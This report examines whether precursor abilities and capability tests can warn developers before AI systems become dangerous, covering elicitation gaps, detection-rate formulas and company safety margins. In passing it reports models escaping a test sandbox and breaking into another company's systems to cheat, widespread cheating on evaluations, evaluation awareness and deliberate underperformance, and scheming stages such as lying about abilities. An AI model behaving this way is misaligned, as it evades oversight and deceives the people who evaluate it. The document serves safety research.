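Finding a component that a dangerous ability requires can still be weak evidence that the danger is near. Suppose that systems already have the component in 90% of the cases where no danger is near. Finding it then raises the estimated chance of danger only from 10% to 11%. A useful precursor must therefore be something that the danger requires and that systems lack until shortly before the danger arrives.

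*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) examines how very small language models acquire induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. One component of this ability is a mechanism that looks back at the previous token. In 30 training runs that differed only in their random starting points, this mechanism always formed before the ability appeared, with a median lead of 975 training updates, or about 15% of a run. Induction also tended to appear earlier in runs where the mechanism formed earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

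Howe also created runs in which induction could not develop. When the training text was a simple artificial language, the component did not form in these runs, so there were no false alarms. In a second language, looking back one token was useful in itself, and the component formed in all ten blocked runs. Howe eliminated these false alarms by requiring an early trace of the ability as well as the component. Few developers can test an alarm this way, because they would have to train large models in which they knew the danger could not arise.

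### Zones, tripwires and ladders

Pistillo and Stix arrange precursors in zones that lead towards a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The early zones include the system's ability to reason about itself and to recognise that others can affect it. Later, the system can work out that it is less likely to achieve its goals if people discover them. It can then lie about its abilities or goals, then do so under strong oversight, and finally game tests without anyone noticing.

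Under their proposal, developers would report each precursor to a government AI safety institute as soon as they found it, before releasing the model. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) goes further and recommends that companies replace their differing thresholds with a standard list of precursors. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), a summary of the two proposals, argues that smaller triggers would make it easier to agree on when to act.

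The scheming example also shows how hard it is to find good precursors, because the useful warnings have to come from the middle of the scale. The earliest zone includes the ability to achieve goals, which almost any useful AI agent has, so detecting it gives little warning. At the other end, testers cannot directly observe a model gaming their tests unnoticed.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai AI Laboratory sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line as a threshold it considers intolerable. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model normally and monitor it. Between the lines, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control the release. Beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development, release or both. The laboratory tested 18 models in 2025 and found none past a red line.

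| Area of risk | Position of the 18 models |
|---|---|
| Hacking; uncontrolled AI research | None past the yellow line |
| Self-replication; deception and scheming | Most below the yellow line, some reasoning models past it |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most past the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | Most possibly past the yellow line |

A model that crosses the yellow line triggers the warning, but nobody knows how far it still is from the red line. The biological and chemical results are even less definite, because the laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line and called for more detailed study.

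A different approach is to define the hardest useful test first and derive the easier ones from it. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) pairs each tripwire, an ability that should trigger strong safeguards, with a "limit eval". A limit eval is the hardest relevant test that evaluators could in principle run within a year or so. For hacking, specialists like those a moderately resourced state employs might use a model to attack organisations that had agreed to take part. If they matched what the best state programmes have achieved, the developer should assume that the model might well have the tripwire capability.

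Limit tests are slow and expensive, so Karnofsky recommends cheaper tests of abilities that a model would need in order to pass them. A model that failed a cheaper test would probably fail the limit test too. This is the same reasoning about components, but evaluators can check it by running both tests on several models. If a model fails the cheaper test but passes the limit test, the cheaper test doesn't measure a prerequisite.

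All these schemes have to specify who is using the model. CSIS represents a harmful outcome as a gate and the resources needed to reach it, such as money, expertise, materials or access, as the rungs of a ladder. A state, a criminal group and a novice start with different rungs, and AI may supply some of the missing ones. The gate's height represents how difficult the outcome is to achieve, not how bad it would be.

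An ability that a model needs when acting alone may be unnecessary when a human helps it. If a model can't obtain laboratory materials, that protects against a novice who can't obtain them either, but it doesn't hinder a well-equipped laboratory. A model can also help a novice with one step without enabling them to complete the whole process. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virus experiment than non-experts using only the internet had. But CSIS also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage process.

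### Why the warning might never come

Barnett and Thiergart argue that milder precursor abilities can provide a warning only if they exist, evaluators can measure them, and evaluators detect them before the dangerous ability emerges. They think nobody can rigorously justify assuming these conditions hold at present.

Some abilities predictably appear before others. For example, a model will probably write basic programs before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But researchers don't understand how abilities arise well enough to establish such an order for dangerous abilities in general. An ability that looks like a prerequisite may be unnecessary, in which case a developer could build a dangerous model without seeing the expected sign.

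Precursor abilities are hard to measure because evaluators test for them with proxy tasks, and a model may do badly on a proxy but still find another way to do the dangerous task. A model can also learn from material it reads while it works, so one that narrowly fails several component tests might pick up what it lacks during the dangerous task itself. Company policies also don't always specify what to measure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one policy, apparently Anthropic's, 25% for defining its thresholds quantitatively. Only the threshold for AI research was precise, and the policy did not explain how the company would measure it.

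Even if a precursor exists and evaluators can measure it, the amount of warning depends on how long before the dangerous ability it appears. If the gap is longer than the interval between tests, at least one test falls within it, and the developer has time to prepare safeguards or stop. Safety policies are designed for this case. If the gap is shorter, one test may find neither ability and the next may find both. More frequent tests would solve that problem.

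Tests for a milder precursor ability would not help if the precursor and the dangerous ability arrived together because a third factor produced both. For example, a new training method might make a model much better at carrying out long plans, which would let it complete both the mild task and the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart also mention better elicitation, which can reveal both abilities in a model that has not changed. There is then no period in which only the precursor is present, however often the developer tests.

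### The order in which abilities have appeared

How common this third case is depends partly on facts about AI models that researchers have begun to study. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the most direct check in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* They examined copies, saved during training, of models from four groups, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, and recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on each of 91 simple tasks. In 38 of these tasks, the model had to combine simpler operations, for example by turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capital letters.

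Abilities appeared in a similar order from model to model. Rank correlations between pairs of models averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, even though some of the models were trained on quite different data. This consistency largely disappeared when Liu and colleagues measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed level of accuracy. A developer who wants to use the order as an early warning should therefore test for a fixed level of accuracy.

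In 22 of 76 cases (29%), the combined ability appeared before at least one of its two components, so someone waiting for both components would have seen the combined ability first. It appeared before one component in 19 cases and before both in 3. In the other 54 cases, it appeared no earlier than either component. Where the combined ability came first, the models may have found another way to the answer, or the tests may have missed a component that a model could already use. These tasks were designed to require their components, but it is much less certain which components a real danger would require.

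Liu and colleagues could also predict how performance on a combined task would develop during training, by comparing the model's internal activity on that task with its activity on others. The predictions were much less accurate when the comparison included only the simple component tasks and no other combinations. The average error rose from 7–20 percentage points, depending on the model, to 19–32. The method also needs examples that a model has answered correctly, so a developer could not use it directly for a dangerous task that no model can yet do.

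Results from leading models show a similar pattern on harder tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 systems released up to October 2025. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of hacking tasks suited to an apprentice. Two years later the best completed 50% on average, and in 2025 one model became the first to complete any task suited to an expert with more than ten years' experience. The success rate on 11 of the replication tests rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. Models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies of themselves and keeping access.

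Models generally completed easier tasks first, and in hacking this gave a year or more of warning. But the best models were still failing half of the apprentice tasks around the time that one completed an expert task. A developer who waited for a model to master the apprentice tasks before worrying about expert ones would have waited too long.

The order in which tasks rank by difficulty may also differ among the strongest models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) compares seven models on about 100 programming tasks. The scores of the two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, correlated at only 0.42 across tasks. On 14 tasks they differed by at least 40 points, with Claude ahead on eight and Astra on six. A precursor that one company identified in its own models might therefore appear late, or not at all, in a competitor's.

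The gap between a milder ability and a dangerous one can be short even when they appear in the expected order. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a "Domino effect", in which networks tend to learn skills one after another and begin some of them just as they finish others. If dangerous abilities behave like this, a developer should react when a precursor starts to improve, because the next skill may already be developing by the time the model has mastered the precursor. In Howe's experiments, halving either the learning rate or the amount of data in each update more than doubled the gap, so a gap measured under one training method may not hold under another.

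### Do the replies to the objection work?

A component ability that the danger requires cannot appear after the danger does, but it can appear at the same time. If the danger consists of having every component, the last one to appear always arrives with the danger, so any warning has to come from the others.

Suppose a dangerous ability requires 20 components, which appear at random times over ten development steps. The last appears on average only half a step after the nineteenth, so an alarm that sounds when one component is missing would usually be too late. An alarm that sounds when the fifteenth appears would give about 2.4 steps of warning on average. If a new training method makes the last five appear at once, even that alarm may leave no time to act.

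A model may also have a component ability in a form that tests don't detect. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained small networks on a task built strictly on top of a simpler one. The networks predicted typical examples of the harder task almost perfectly but had learned the simpler task only unevenly. Nobody has shown that large models behave this way. If they do, a model could fail a test of a component ability and still carry out most of the dangerous task.

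Developers can also watch several precursors, since the chance that none appears in time is lower than the chance that any given one doesn't. This helps less if the precursors can fail through a shared cause, such as a training method that produces the danger and all its precursors at once. The table assumes that each precursor has a 20% chance of not appearing in time. In the last column, a shared cause accounts for 5 of those 20 percentage points.

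| Precursors watched | Chance of no warning if failures are independent | Chance of no warning with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% |

Three precursors would be more than enough if they failed independently, but if their failures have a shared cause, no number of precursors can bring the chance of missing the danger below 5%. The general factor in AI abilities makes a shared cause quite plausible, because whatever raises general ability can raise a precursor and a dangerous ability in the same step. More precursors also mean more false alarms. If each of three precursors has an independent 20% chance of a false alarm and the developer reacts to any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 49%.

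Limit tests may detect dangers that the precursors miss, and Karnofsky proposes them partly as a backstop in case abilities advance quickly. But a limit test mainly shows whether the tested model is itself dangerous, so if the precursors gave no warning, the developer would detect the danger only after training the model. That may be soon enough to prevent misuse, since the developer can keep the model from the public, provided that nobody steals it. It may be too late if the model acts against its developer's intentions, because Barnett and Thiergart point out that training it and using it inside the company could already lead to a loss of control.

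A limit test can give earlier warning if evaluators record how far a model gets. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute divides one simulated attack on a computer network into nine stages and reports results for each of the first three. By late 2025, models increasingly completed the easiest of the three but seldom the other two. Such partial results are also precursors, but models can still become able to complete the later stages all at once.

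### Unforeseen paths and unforeseen dangers

Each component ability is necessary only for a particular path to the dangerous one. A thief who can't pick locks might bribe a guard instead, and a lock-picking test wouldn't detect that. Testing for more precursors doesn't help if they all belong to the path that evaluators had in mind. Barnett and Thiergart argue that AI systems may be especially likely to find other paths because they learn from different material and in different ways than people do.

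CSIS describes a July 2026 case in which OpenAI was testing models' hacking abilities in an isolated environment. To solve the problem the evaluators had set, the models escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

Limit tests suit this problem better than component tests, as long as evaluators score the result and leave the method open. Karnofsky mentions the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked recent physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information. The laboratory didn't have to guess which skills they would use. A test of whether a model can help people break into a cooperating organisation has the same advantage, but it will miss any path that the test environment blocks.

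None of these methods can test specifically for a harm that nobody has imagined, because there is no path to divide into components and no outcome to use as a limit test. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model that also learns from genetic data and notices a biological threat that people have overlooked. But lists of known dangers change quickly. The Shanghai laboratory updated its assessment in February 2026, about seven months after the first. The update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), added tests for agents that pick up unsafe habits from their stored memories and for agents that interact on a social network.

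For dangers that nobody has identified in advance, a developer can watch only the abilities that many different harms would require, such as carrying out long plans, recovering from mistakes and learning new skills during a task. These abilities also make AI systems commercially useful, so companies improve them deliberately and leading models already have them to some degree. Their presence is therefore only weak evidence that a new danger is close. A sharp improvement in several of them at once would be stronger evidence, even if nobody could say which danger to expect.

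## Can the present system's abilities be measured well enough?

Whether a developer watches for particular precursors or for a general rise in ability, it first has to know what its present model can do. A model that completes a task clearly has the ability to do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or may have lacked a tool, run out of time or misunderstood the instructions. Barnett and Thiergart therefore treat test results as lower bounds on what a model can do, which leave its full ability unknown.

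Repeating a test reduces uncertainty only about how the model performs with the same prompt, tools and amount of time. If a model fails all of 20 attempts, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is below 14%. If it fails all of 100, the tester can be equally confident that the rate is below 3%. But the same model might succeed most of the time if it had a debugger or ten times as long to think.

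The elicitation gap is the difference between the abilities testers observe and those the best elicitation would bring out. A large gap makes a test less likely to raise an alarm when a danger is near, so the absence of an alarm is less reassuring.

### Project Naptime

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting flaws in small programs. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, averaged 5% on the buffer overflow tasks, in which an attacker gives a program more data than it has room for. Meta's researchers concluded that language models, in their state at the time, were unlikely to disrupt this kind of work.

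Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. A model received a program's source code and had to reply with an input that would break the program, without first writing out its reasoning or trying anything. Human specialists work by trial and error. Glazunov and Brand built a system called Naptime, which let a model browse the code, run scripts, watch the program in a debugger and check whether its attack had worked. The table gives average scores on the buffer overflow tasks, with partial credit for near misses.

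| Model | Original set-up, 1 attempt | Original set-up, best of 20 | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |

GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% in Meta's paper and 2% when Glazunov and Brand repeated the test. With tools, it scored 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed ten.

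The original test also hid the difference between generations. With 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo scored almost the same, so a developer comparing them would have seen little progress. With tools, GPT-4 Turbo did nearly five times as well. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained very little, apparently because a model needs a certain level of skill to use such tools.

Sometimes a much smaller change was enough. Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling the models to find and exploit a vulnerability, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's best score rose from 26% to 72%.

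A second group of tasks had the opposite fault. GPT-4 Turbo scored 76% with Naptime, but some of the programs contained an unintended flaw that made them easy to crash. After Glazunov and Brand removed the flaw, the score fell to 55%. The two thought models would have to improve substantially before they could make a real difference to security researchers, who first have to work out where in a large system to look.

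### What tools, time and training add

The models in that experiment are long out of date, but newer ones show the same effect. Part of the effect comes from scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and helps it divide up its work. On SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% compared with the leading model in a basic scaffold. New models in basic scaffolds scored lower than the previous generation in its best one. The advantage of the best scaffolds has since shrunk, possibly because scaffolds have become less important, because scores were nearing the top of the test, or because nobody had yet built good scaffolds for the newest models.

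Thinking time also makes a large difference to test scores. Testers usually limit it by capping the number of tokens a model can process in one attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with caps ten to a thousand times their usual level, and let the models revise their answers. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual caps in hacking, research mathematics and work at a computer terminal, but levelled off early on HealthBench, a test of medical advice.

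In one version of this experiment, the models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, which an ordinary user often couldn't provide. This is fairly realistic for hacking, since an intruder usually finds out whether a break-in has worked.

A fixed cap on tokens affects the longest tasks most. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

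AISI also calculated the length of hacking task that leading models could complete 80% of the time. Raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14, or 2.8 doublings. AISI had estimated, using the lower cap, that the length doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, the lower cap made the models look about 13 months less advanced than they were.

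The gap between results at the lower and higher token caps has been growing, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A developer therefore can't correct for it by a fixed amount. Among models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in measured ability was about 60% steeper with the higher cap. A developer that tested only with the lower cap would underestimate both its models' abilities and how quickly they were approaching a threshold.

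Attackers can close this gap without much money or skill. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The gains showed no sign of levelling off, and the person running the model needed no technical sophistication to get them.

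Testers can at least check why a model failed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an exercise in which one model reached its token limit in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Another reached it in only 19%, so its failures are better evidence that it lacked the ability.

Even a long and expensive test can fail to show whether a model has a particular ability. A preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos failed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that the model was not necessarily bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the exercise's ordinary computer systems. AISI reported that a later checkpoint of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

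People who rely on published research have an even less accurate picture. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models tested in academic papers with the best ones available at the time. The median paper was 10.45 points behind on Epoch AI's capability index, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on. Small shortcomings in a test can also compound. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine independent shortcomings each reduced a model's measured ability by 10%, the test would show only 39% of its actual ability.

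### How late an imperfect test sounds

With a few assumptions, one can calculate how far past a threshold a model is likely to get before anyone notices. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) measure danger on a single scale and assume that tests are spread all along it. The tests detect only dangers within the model's true level, and only some of the time, at a rate of r per unit of the scale (the tests' sensitivity). The testers estimate the model's level as the highest danger they have detected, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

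Suppose the model has passed some line by a distance d. The testers notice only if at least one test in that stretch succeeds. Divide the stretch into n short pieces, each with a chance of about rd/n of producing a success. The chance that none of them does is (1 − rd/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−rd) as the pieces become shorter. The chance of detecting that the model has passed the line is therefore

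P(detection) = 1 − e^(−rd).

| Distance beyond the line | Chance of detection, r = 0.5 | Chance of detection, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 39% | 86% |
| 2 | 63% | 98% |
| 4 | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 95% | over 99.9% |

With a sensitivity of 0.5, a model gets 2 units past the line on average before the testers notice. If the line is the danger threshold, they always notice late, because they have no chance of detecting the crossing until it has happened.

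Lowering the alert threshold starts the same curve earlier. If the alert threshold is 2 units below the danger threshold and the tests' sensitivity, r, is 0.5, there is a 63% chance that the alarm has sounded by the time a model becomes dangerous. At 6 units below, the chance is 95%. The developer could instead improve its tests. The chance depends on r multiplied by the distance between the two thresholds, so raising r to 2 gives a 98% chance with an alert threshold only 2 units below.

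Sensitivity may well be lower for more severe dangers, where tests are harder to design. Bova and colleagues consider a danger scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5. If sensitivity (r) is 0.5 at every level, there is an 8% chance that a model reaches the top without anyone noticing that it crossed the threshold. If r falls to 0.1 from level 6 onwards, the chance is 41%. But they advise against concentrating all testing around the threshold, because a developer then sees no upward trend before its model reaches the threshold and may conclude that the danger is far away.

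The model leaves out false alarms, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge. This omission is serious when the estimate is the highest danger detected, because a single false alarm at the severe end can raise the estimate. Suppose tests for dangers beyond the AI system's abilities produce false alarms at a rate of only 0.05 per unit. Over ten units, the chance of at least one false alarm is 39%.

A single scale also can't represent a system that is dangerous because it combines several moderate abilities, which Bova and colleagues consider the source of the greatest risks. The formula assumes that tests fail independently, but in the Naptime case one bad set-up lowered the scores on a whole group of tasks. If there is a 20% chance that such a fault hides every sign of danger, the chance of detection can never exceed 80%, however capable the model becomes. Nobody has worked out r for real tests,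 so a developer can use the formula to see what kind of test it needs, but not how late its present tests would give warning.

### Arguing that a system is too weak

Developers sometimes have to use a system's failure on ability tests as evidence that it is safe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. In the simplest kind, which Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues call an inability argument in *Safety Cases* (2024), the developer claims that the system is too weak to cause the harm even without any restrictions.

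To make the argument, testers first work out plans by which the system, or someone using it, could cause the harm. They then design safe proxy tasks that the system must be able to do to carry out those plans. For example, a system that had to support itself on the internet might need to open an account on a website that offers paid online work. The testers train the system further on human demonstrations of these tasks and show that it still fails. The argument is convincing only if the training would have brought out any ability the system had, the system will not become more capable while it is in use, and the testers are roughly as good as real attackers at thinking of plans.

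Training can fail to bring out an ability if there are too few demonstrations, or if they leave out the method by which the system would succeed. Barnett and Thiergart add that nobody can demonstrate an ability that no human has. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes an attempt to find out how dangerous other people could make gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, by training it further. It lists several things that might have raised the model's scores, including better scaffolds, specialised hacking software and choosing the best of many attempts. Uncertainty also accumulates when an argument about a system's abilities rests on several claims. If five independent claims are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%.

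Inability arguments therefore need a margin. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing systems on components and easier versions of the dangerous task, to show that they are far from able to do the whole task. The margin has to cover both abilities the testers missed and improvements users make later. GPT-4 Turbo's 5% would have looked like a wide margin to anyone who relied on the score. Repeated failure at much easier tasks, with good tools and plenty of time, would have been better evidence.

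Barnett and Thiergart deny that present methods can establish an upper bound on what a system can do. But they accept that preventing misuse requires less, because testers only have to bring out more of the system's abilities than attackers could. Testers may have an advantage if they can use versions without safety training and nobody steals the model. It is harder to rule out danger from a system acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human has found a way to bring out.

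The measurements of thinking time help somewhat with misuse. If a model's score levels off long before its tokens run out, more tokens alone are less likely to change the result, and AISI now looks for the smallest number of tokens at which this happens. But McFadyen and colleagues point out that a poor set-up can also make a score level off.

Companies still make inability claims in their system cards, the reports they publish on new models. Anthropic states in the card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) that the model is "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. It also judges that Opus 5 poses no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, a form of the dominance argument. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 itself remained below the company's higher chemical and biological threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Clymer and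 colleagues expected inability arguments to stop working in this way, because an AI that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities.

### Tests that are too easy

A test is saturated when models pass nearly all of it, so it no longer shows how much better one model is than another. If the hardest task in a test is at level 6 on the danger scale, models at levels 6 and 9 can both score close to 100%. Bova and colleagues model this as zero sensitivity above level 6, so the estimated danger level stays at 6 however dangerous later systems become.

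A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 trained only to be helpful scored within the range for one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic noted that the test appeared saturated and relied on simulation, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model could manipulate real people.

Testers can delay saturation by limiting thinking time, but then they underestimate the model's abilities. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that if AISI removed its token cap, models would succeed too often for it to calculate time horizons reliably. Harder tasks would solve both problems, but they take longer to build and cost more to run.

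### Behaviour under test and in use

Even a difficult test with a generous budget takes place under artificial conditions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the difference between test results before release and real-world performance the evaluation gap. In one study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, though their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable models. Testers also can't anticipate everything users will try. For example, putting a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get around some models' safety training.

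A model can also appear to have completed a difficult task when it has only exploited a fault in the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to check how a model succeeded before they count the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

A genuine success on a prepared task may also not carry over to the outside world. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) examines whether AI agents can attack smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The agents exploited the flaws in 61.1% of the prepared tasks but in none of the real incidents. The test on real incidents was stricter, because the agents received no hints and had to make a net profit. They might do better with other tools or more time, so a developer can't tell from these two figures how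 close the agents are to stealing real money.

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) reports that the model mentioned the possibility of a test much more often than earlier models did. Its internal activity also appeared to depend largely on whether it was in a test or in real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that if a model used such knowledge to underperform deliberately, the developer might release it without the safeguards it needed. Giving such a model a larger token budget would not necessarily reveal what it could do.

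## How wide must the safety margin be, and does it survive faster progress?

Even a test that reveals everything a model can do works as a warning only if the developer still has time to act on the result. Companies therefore set an alert threshold below the danger threshold, and a test result that reaches it triggers safeguards or closer study. The distance between the two thresholds is the safety margin, which company documents call a safety buffer. Companies have usually measured this margin in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm lets a developer get the same results from half the computation, adopting it doubles effective compute.

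### From distance to time

Suppose a precursor appears at some level of effective compute, and the danger appears at G times that level. The developer tests its models each time effective compute has grown by a factor of S. In the worst case, it tests just before the precursor appears and finds nothing. By the next test, effective compute has grown by a factor of S, so only a factor of G/S remains before the danger. If effective compute grows at a continuous rate g, and testing takes time T, the least warning the developer can get is

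W = (ln G − ln S) / g − T.

If G = 10, S = 6 and effective compute grows tenfold a year, then g is ln 10, or 2.3. Leaving out testing time, W is 0.51/2.3 = 0.22 years, or about 2.7 months. Up to 9.3 of the 12 months that tenfold growth takes can pass before the developer tests again. A test that happens to come just as the precursor appears gives the full 12 months of warning. The average is 7.3 months, but a developer can't count on that much because it doesn't know when the precursor appeared.

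If testing takes three months and training continues in the meantime, the 2.7 months run out before the developer has a result. Pausing training during the tests would solve that problem, but it would not help if G were smaller than S, because the danger could then arrive before the next test. With G = 3 and S = 6, there is a 39% chance that the precursor and the danger both appear between the same two tests.

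### The numbers that companies chose

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, called for testing a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It also called for tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold margin so that training could safely continue during the tests.

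If a model reached the alert threshold before the required protections were ready, Anthropic would pause training and study how dangerous the model was. If the model was close to the next danger level, training would resume only once the protections were in place. If it had already passed that level, Anthropic would tightly restrict access to its parameters and consider deleting them. Before each training run, the company would also forecast how likely the new model was to reach the next level.

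In the 2024 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It planned to design tests that it was confident a model would pass at least one sixfold increase in effective compute before reaching a critical level. If a test gave only that minimum margin, the margin would equal the compute interval between tests, and in the worst case the developer would get its first warning just as the model became dangerous.

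The table applies the formula to these figures, leaving out testing time. Effective compute that grows hundredfold a year grows tenfold every six months, which is twice as fast as tenfold a year.

| Case | Margin (G) | Interval (S) | Least warning, tenfold growth a year | Least warning, hundredfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 6 | 4 | 2.1 months | 1.1 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 | 6 | None | None |
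| Testing at every doubling | 6 | 2 | 5.7 months | 2.9 months |
| The worked example | 10 | 6 | 2.7 months | 1.3 months |
| Margin smaller than interval | 3 | 6 | −3.6 months | −1.8 months |

When a developer spaces its tests by effective compute, faster progress makes it test more often. Doubling the speed of progress halves the warning time but can't by itself make it negative. However, the tests also take time. At the doubled speed, Anthropic's figures leave 1.1 months of warning, so a month of testing would use up almost all of it, and testing for longer than 1.1 months would make it negative.

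Tests at fixed dates are more vulnerable to faster progress. Suppose the margin is sixfold and the developer tests every six months. At tenfold growth a year, a model takes 9.3 months to cross the margin, so the developer gets at least 3.3 months' warning. At hundredfold growth, it takes only 4.7 months, and the test may come as much as 1.3 months after the model becomes dangerous. Growth between tests has risen from about threefold to tenfold, because doubling the rate of progress squares the growth over the same interval.

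Anthropic's experience shows why companies might still prefer longer intervals. Anthropic (2026) reports in its history of the policy that it completed one round of tests three days late in 2024 because its staff needed more time to draw out the models' abilities. It then extended the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. A rushed test may miss the precursor, so testing more often does not always give more warning.

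Anthropic also acknowledged in October 2024 that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. Its methods could not predict the margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

The formula treats G as known, but a developer can only estimate it. Suppose the best estimate is sixfold, with a standard deviation of a factor of two on a logarithmic scale, so the true figure could easily be half or twice as much. There is then a 28% chance that the margin is less than fourfold, in which case a developer could discover the danger too late even if it tested exactly on schedule.

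### How the policies changed

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0. It explained that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Several smaller revisions followed. The latest version Anthropic (2026) listed on 2 December was 3.4, in force since July.

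Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer includes the fixed interval and safety margin, but it still defines dangerous levels of ability. The company also says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular assessment | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | A risk report every three to six months |
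| Extra assessment | None at fixed times | When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal one poses significantly greater risks |
| Safety margin | Sixfold | No fixed figure |
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training | Delay in certain situations, such as when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors |

The extra assessments partly make up for the calendar schedule, because they follow changes in the models. But Anthropic is required to produce an analysis only after it notices that a model is significantly more capable. The 2023 rule was cruder, but an outsider who knew the effective compute could have checked whether a test was due.

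Under the new policy, if Anthropic redacts important parts of a risk report on a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, at least one external reviewer must see a much fuller version and publish its views. Anthropic remains free to pause in other situations and says it would strongly consider doing so. It can therefore still act on a warning, but outsiders have less reason to expect that it will.

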